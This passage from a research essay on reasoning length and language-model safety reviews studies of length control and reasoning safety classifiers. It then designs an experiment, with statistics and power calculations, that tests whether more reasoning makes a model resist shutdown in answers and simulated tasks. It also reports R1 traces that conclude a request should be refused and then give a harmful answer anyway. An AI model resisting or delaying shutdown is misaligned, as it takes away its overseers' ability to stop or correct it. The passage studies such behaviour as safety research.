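The same study prompted seven reasoning models to answer without step-by-step reasoning, but five of them reasoned anyway. OpenAI has also found that reasoning models are poor at controlling their reasoning traces, and get worse with more post-training.

| Model | Stopped reasoning? | Normal calibration | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Yes | 0.45 | 0.22 |
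| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| QwQ 32B | No | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | No | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 Nano | No | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The paper suggests that o4-mini's safety depends on reasoning as it answers, since its calibration fell by 0.23 when it stopped. But the five models that kept reasoning lost an average of 0.20, so the instruction itself seems to have made most models worse. It's also uncertain whether o4-mini stopped at all, because OpenAI doesn't show users the model's full reasoning traces.

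The missing control is a way to stop the reasoning without an instruction, such as the empty trace in SafeChain's ZeroThink condition. Researchers could also give the same instruction to non-reasoning models, in which any change in calibration would have to come from the instruction's wording.

### Training a model to follow a requested length

A model that reliably follows a requested length would avoid many of these problems. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that each ended with an instruction to think for a given number of tokens. The reward was:

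reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |tokens requested − tokens used|

Correctness is scored as 1 or 0. If the prompt requests 1,000 tokens, a correct answer that uses 2,000 scores 0.7, and a wrong answer of exactly 1,000 tokens scores 0. After training, the model missed the requested length by about 3% on average in mathematics and by 20% to 40% in other subjects.

Balaji, Chen and colleagues (September 2025) adapted this method to safety in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*. They kept the length penalty but replaced correctness with a safety score from Llama-Guard. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one on SafeChain's training prompts, giving each prompt a random target length of up to 4,000 tokens. On 60 harmful requests, the trained models' responses became safer as the requested length rose from 512 to 3,600 tokens.

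Comparing one of these trained models with itself at different reasoning lengths keeps the weights the same, and only one number in the prompt changes. The model was also trained to finish its reasoning at many lengths, so researchers don't need to cut a trace off or insert "Wait" to extend it. Unnatural traces are therefore less of a concern than they are with budget forcing.

Comparing the trained model with the original is much less informative. The original had been trained only on mathematics and science, while the new version's training added safety prompts, a safety reward and 300 more rounds. Any of these changes could explain why its responses were safer. Isolating the effect of length control would require another copy trained with the same prompts and safety reward but no length penalty.

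Even the comparison across lengths has weaknesses. Llama-Guard supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so the models may have learned to score well with that particular grader. The test also included no harmless requests. With 60 requests and one response to each, a safe rate of 40% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Length control is poor outside mathematics, so the results also need a manipulation check on the safety prompts.

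The trend could also come from the training. A model might learn safe behaviour more easily for long targets than for short ones, and a different reward might reverse the trend.

### Classifiers that reason in one sentence

Safety classifiers such as Llama-Guard usually label a text without writing any reasoning. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) studied how much reasoning these classifiers need. The researchers gave R1 a large set of texts with the correct labels and had it explain each label, in about 300 tokens on average. R1 then condensed its explanations into shorter versions, the shortest being a single sentence of about 15 tokens. The researchers trained a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each version.

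The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Training | Standard safety tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without reasoning | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| One-sentence traces | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Full traces | 0.841 | 0.878 |

One sentence of reasoning worked as well as a full trace on the standard tests. Full traces helped on only one of the two custom-policy tests, in which a policy can contradict the usual rules by, for example, allowing slurs in a game. Longer reasoning may be more useful when a classifier has to apply rules it wasn't trained on.

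Writing out the reasoning may not matter much on familiar rules. The researchers trained another classifier on an even mix of examples with and without reasoning traces, and it scored 0.846 on the standard tests with reasoning on and 0.847 with it off. Training on traces had evidently helped the classifier even when it didn't write any.

These results don't show that 15 tokens would have been enough to work out the answers. The short traces summarise longer ones, and R1 had the correct label before it wrote either. Each length also required a separately trained classifier, so the comparison lacks a control in which a single classifier reasons at several lengths on the same texts.

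Judging harm in a given text is also a different task from behaving safely. A classifier often sees the finished response, whereas a model answering a user has to decide what to do before the response exists. That model has also learned to be helpful, and may comply with a request it has recognised as harmful. Zhang and colleagues found traces in which R1 concluded that it should refuse and then gave a harmful answer. An agent may also take several actions before the harm becomes apparent.

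The same researchers also tested short traces on models' own responses. Training on short traces lowered the average attack success rate to 7%, close to the 6% for the improved long ones, and the rate of wrongful refusals was similar. So brief reasoning can be enough to refuse harmful requests too. But GPT-4o wrote the short traces and R1 the long ones, under different instructions, so the two sets differed in more than length. A cleaner comparison would use one model to write traces of several lengths for the same requests.

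## A study design that combines the controls

No single control rules out every rival explanation, but one study could combine most of the controls. It could test whether more reasoning makes a model less willing to accept shutdown, measuring both what the model says and what it does in a simulated task. Kaplan (2026) came close to this design in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, whether it would let its operator stop or modify it, using four reasoning budgets and also meaningless filler in place of reasoning. But Kaplan aimed to detect changes that come from fine-tuning, and the model only answered questions in a chat.

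### Prompts and conditions

The researchers would use an open model with an effort setting, such as gpt-oss-120b, because some conditions require them to write text into the model's reasoning trace. They would write 200 questions about shutdown and 200 simulated tasks. In answering each question, the model could accept shutdown, accept it with reservations, or state that it would resist, and only stating that it would resist would count as unsafe. In each task, the model would learn partway through that someone is about to shut it down, and its instructions would give shutdown priority over the task. Trying to prevent or delay the shutdown would count as unsafe.

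The model would respond to each prompt ten times at low, medium and high effort, with all the runs in random order. Difficulty can't explain a difference between settings because the prompts are the same. The random order makes it unlikely that changes in the system running the model would be mistaken for an effect of effort. Kaplan found that results for one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between servers, which could create a false effect if each setting ran on a different server.

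Three settings are better than two because safety may not steadily rise or fall with reasoning length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that, among models that had learned to write at different lengths, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. A study with only the two extremes could miss a similar peak in safety.

Suppose traces average 300 tokens at low effort and 900 at high effort. Five more conditions would edit the traces, and the model would always give its answer at the low setting:

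- In two conditions, the software would extend a low-effort trace to about 900 tokens, using "Wait" in one and "Next" in the other. If only "Wait" changed the answers, the likely cause would be the word and not the extra reasoning.
- In the filler condition, the software would add 600 tokens of dots to a low-effort trace. This tests whether extra tokens matter when they add no reasoning.
- In the condensed condition, a second model would shorten a high-effort trace to about 300 tokens but keep every argument. This tests whether the arguments still matter without the length.
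- In the reworded condition, the second model would rewrite the high-effort trace at its original length. This tests whether rewriting changes the answers by itself.

The table shows what three simple explanations would predict if the unsafe rate rose from 40% at low effort to 53% at high effort, a change as large as Claude Sonnet 4's.

| Trace before the answer | Tokens | Length matters | Arguments matter | Setting matters |
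|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, low effort | 300 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Natural, high effort | 900 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Short trace, extended with either word | 900 | 53% | 40–53% | 40% |
| Short trace with filler | 900 | 53% | 40% | 40% |
| Long trace, condensed | 300 | 40% | 53% | 40% |
| Long trace, reworded | 900 | 53% | 53% | 40% |

Length itself would be the best explanation if all the 900-token conditions had similar rates, whatever filled the tokens, and condensing a trace brought the rate back down. If the arguments matter, we can predict only a range for extended traces, because a model that continues a short trace may or may not reach the arguments it would have found at high effort. Real results would probably fall between the predictions in the columns.

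### Making the edits fair

The reworded condition is necessary because rewriting can itself do damage. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick* (2026) reports that success fell from 68 of 69 cases to 59 with a paraphrase that kept 90% to 110% of the original reasoning's word count. Without this control, researchers could mistake the harm from rewriting for the effect of a shorter trace.

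Condensing a trace is better than cutting it at a fixed point, because the position of the cut also matters. *ROM* (2026) compared cuts based on the reasoning's content with fixed cuts that kept the same overall share of tokens. Accuracy was 6.7 to 16.0 points higher with the content-based cuts.

Filler needs to have no content. Kaplan first tried a passage of the model's own reasoning about a trip to Kyoto as filler, and most of the answers that followed were about the trip. Repeated dots did not cause this problem.

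The researchers would also have to check the extended traces for loops. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) lengthened traces by altering the model's internal activity, without inserting any words. Small alterations produced real additional reasoning, with loops in fewer than 1% of cases, but large ones produced text that was no longer meaningful computation. This method could serve as a third kind of extension.

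If researchers choose which traces to edit before seeing any answers, they can't favour the ones that suit a hypothesis. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes this precaution in a study of conversation histories, where the researchers picked 300 cases in advance and got usable results from 264. They matched the length of their neutral replacement text by counting words, but a study of reasoning length should count tokens instead.

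*U-Space* (2026) points out that even a length-matched comparison "remains observational", which is a reason to edit traces rather than compare natural ones of different lengths, even though editing takes more work. Its experiment placed increasingly long counting sequences before a fixed answer. Matching natural examples by length can also exclude most of the data. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), pairing reasoning problems with factual questions of nearly the same length left only 20 usable examples.

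### The statistical model

A regression can separate differences between prompts, settings and individual responses. For a response to prompt i at setting s:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α_i + β_s + γ × (L − L̄_is)

Here p is the chance of an unsafe answer, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. α_i is the log-odds for prompt i at low effort. β_s is the change from that baseline at setting s, so it is zero for low effort and has separate values for medium and high. L is the response's length on a scale where each doubling adds 1, and L̄_is is the average of L for the same prompt and setting. γ is the change in log-odds when a response is twice as long as usual for its prompt and setting.

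The logarithm lets one effect apply to prompts with very different baselines. Raising an unsafe rate from 40% to 53% multiplies the odds by 1.69, which makes β about 0.53. The same β would raise a 5% baseline to only about 8%.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend models of this kind, called generalised linear mixed models. These models treat the prompt baselines as draws from a wider population. They can also let the effect of the setting vary between prompts, as the effect probably would here.

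Randomisation protects only β. The researchers choose the setting and run every prompt at all of them, so neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning can influence which setting a response gets. They do not assign L, so a response may run long because the model has already begun to object to shutdown, and γ would then show an association even if length had no effect. In the simulated tasks, an agent that resists may also write more because it takes more steps. L should therefore count only the reasoning between the shutdown notice and the agent's first action after it.

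The choice of average also matters. If L̄ covered all three settings, most high-effort responses would be longer than average. The length term would then absorb part of the setting's effect, and β would no longer be the effect of raising the setting. *Random-Effects, Fixed-Effects and the within-between Specification for Clustered Data* discusses the general method of separating differences within groups from differences between them.

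The main result should still come from a version without the length term. If a higher setting works by making the model reason for longer, adjusting for length could remove the effect that the researchers want to measure. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) adjusted several measures of model behaviour for the logarithm of output length, and they warn that this may also have removed variation that came from reasoning.

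### How many responses the study needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power and a 5% two-sided test. This means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula, which for independent responses reduces to:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

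To distinguish acceptance rates of 60% and 47%, the study needs:

n = 7.85 × (0.240 + 0.249) / 0.13² ≈ 227 responses per condition

Resistance in the simulated tasks may be much rarer. Distinguishing a rate of 3% from 5% takes about 1,500 responses per condition, and Kaplan calculates that distinguishing 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000.

Ten responses to one prompt carry less information than ten responses to different prompts, because they tend to agree. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* deals with the same problem among students in one class. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a correction called the design effect, where m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them:

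design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

With 200 prompts, ten samples of each and a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. For estimating a single rate, the 2,000 responses therefore give about as much information as 364 independent ones. Sampling each prompt 100 times would raise this only to 396. New prompts add much more, as long as they don't just reword existing ones. Kaplan tested six paraphrases of each question about being stopped or modified, but treated the question, not the paraphrase, as the independent unit.

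The 364 figure applies to claims about shutdown prompts in general. *New Report*, a summary by the US standards agency NIST of work by Keller and colleagues, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. If a claim covers only these 200 prompts, the differences between them add no uncertainty, so the estimate is more precise.

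Lowering the temperature to make responses more consistent would not help. Miller shows that this can reduce the variance within each prompt but increase the variance between prompts, which repeated sampling can't reduce. For example, a model that accepts a prompt 60% of the time may always accept it at a temperature of zero.

### Using the same prompts in every condition

Running the same prompts in every condition recovers much of the lost precision. If some questions provoke more resistance than others at every setting, that difference cancels when each prompt serves as its own comparison. In Miller's formula:

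variance of the difference = (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / n

Here n is the number of prompts, and K is the number of samples per prompt in each condition. σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much responses to the same prompt vary. ω² measures how much the difference between conditions varies from prompt to prompt, and it shrinks as the prompts' rates in the two conditions become more correlated.

The table uses 200 prompts per condition, ten samples per prompt, unsafe rates near 50%, and a correlation of 0.5 between responses to the same prompt.

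| Prompts in the two conditions | Standard error | Effect detectable with 80% power | Equivalent independent responses per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 3.7 points | 10.4 points | 364 |
| Same, rates correlated at 0.8 | 1.9 points | 5.4 points | 1,333 |
| Same, rates perfectly correlated | 1.1 points | 3.1 points | 4,000 |

The last figure exceeds the 2,000 responses collected because independent responses would still contain differences between prompts, which the pairing removes.

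Using the same prompts in both conditions matters most for rare behaviour. With ten samples per prompt and the same correlations, distinguishing a 3% rate from a 5% rate would take about 830 prompts per condition if the prompts differed, but about 240 if both conditions shared them. These formulas are rough for rare events, so the researchers should check the numbers by simulation. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for comparing evaluations with standard errors that account for repeated sampling.

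### What to report

The report should state how many reasoning tokens and how many answer tokens the model used in each condition. In one of Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B had a total limit of 256 tokens and used all of them on reasoning, so it gave no answer. Verma recommends publishing the limit, the distribution of actual lengths, the share of responses that reached the limit and the stopping rules.

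An unfinished response is neither acceptance nor resistance, and leaving it out can bias the result. If 10% of high-effort responses never finish and half of the others are unsafe, the unsafe rate for all responses could be anywhere from 45% to 55%. Kaplan's main experiments discarded unfinished responses and asked again. These experiments found a shift of only 1 point towards self-interested answers in a version of Qwen trained mostly on harmful medical advice, too small to distinguish from chance. When Kaplan cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and let the model answer, the shift was about 4 points and detectable. The shift may therefore have been largest in the responses with the longest reasoning, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

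Grading adds errors that collecting more responses can't remove. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors in safety and ideology applications were 53% to 70% too small when calculated without sources of variation such as the choice of grading model and the wording of its prompt. The shutdown study should use several graders and prompt wordings, and the graders should not be told which condition each response came from.

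Running one condition twice would show how large a difference chance can produce. Kaplan did this for 40 versions of the models and compared the two samples of each. On questions about self-interest, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, which is the number expected by chance.

The researchers should also publish every task they ran, including those with flat or noisy results, and name their main tests in advance. This design would have two main tests comparing high with low effort, one for statements and one for conduct. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for multiple tests, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Distinguishing 60% from 47% takes 227 independent responses per condition with a single test, 275 with two tests and 385 with ten.

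A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that effort has no effect. For that, the researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. They might decide in advance that anything under 5 points is negligible, and claim equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. (A 90% interval allows a 5% error on each side.)

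Suppose the observed difference is 1 point. With the standard error of 1.9 from the table, the interval runs from −2.2 to 4.2 and passes. With different prompts and a standard error of 3.7, it runs from −5.1 to 7.1 and fails. If there were truly no difference, the study would need about 260 shared prompts for an 80% chance of passing. Sampling 260 questions and 260 tasks ten times each in all eight conditions would produce 41,600 responses.

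The simulated tasks need a narrower margin, since a doubling of resistance from 3% to 6% would fall within a 5-point margin. Equivalence also holds only for the conditions tested. Kaplan showed that, with reasoning on, a model trained on data that was three-quarters harmful declined self-interested options at a rate within 3 points of that of a model trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same model declined them 30 points less often.
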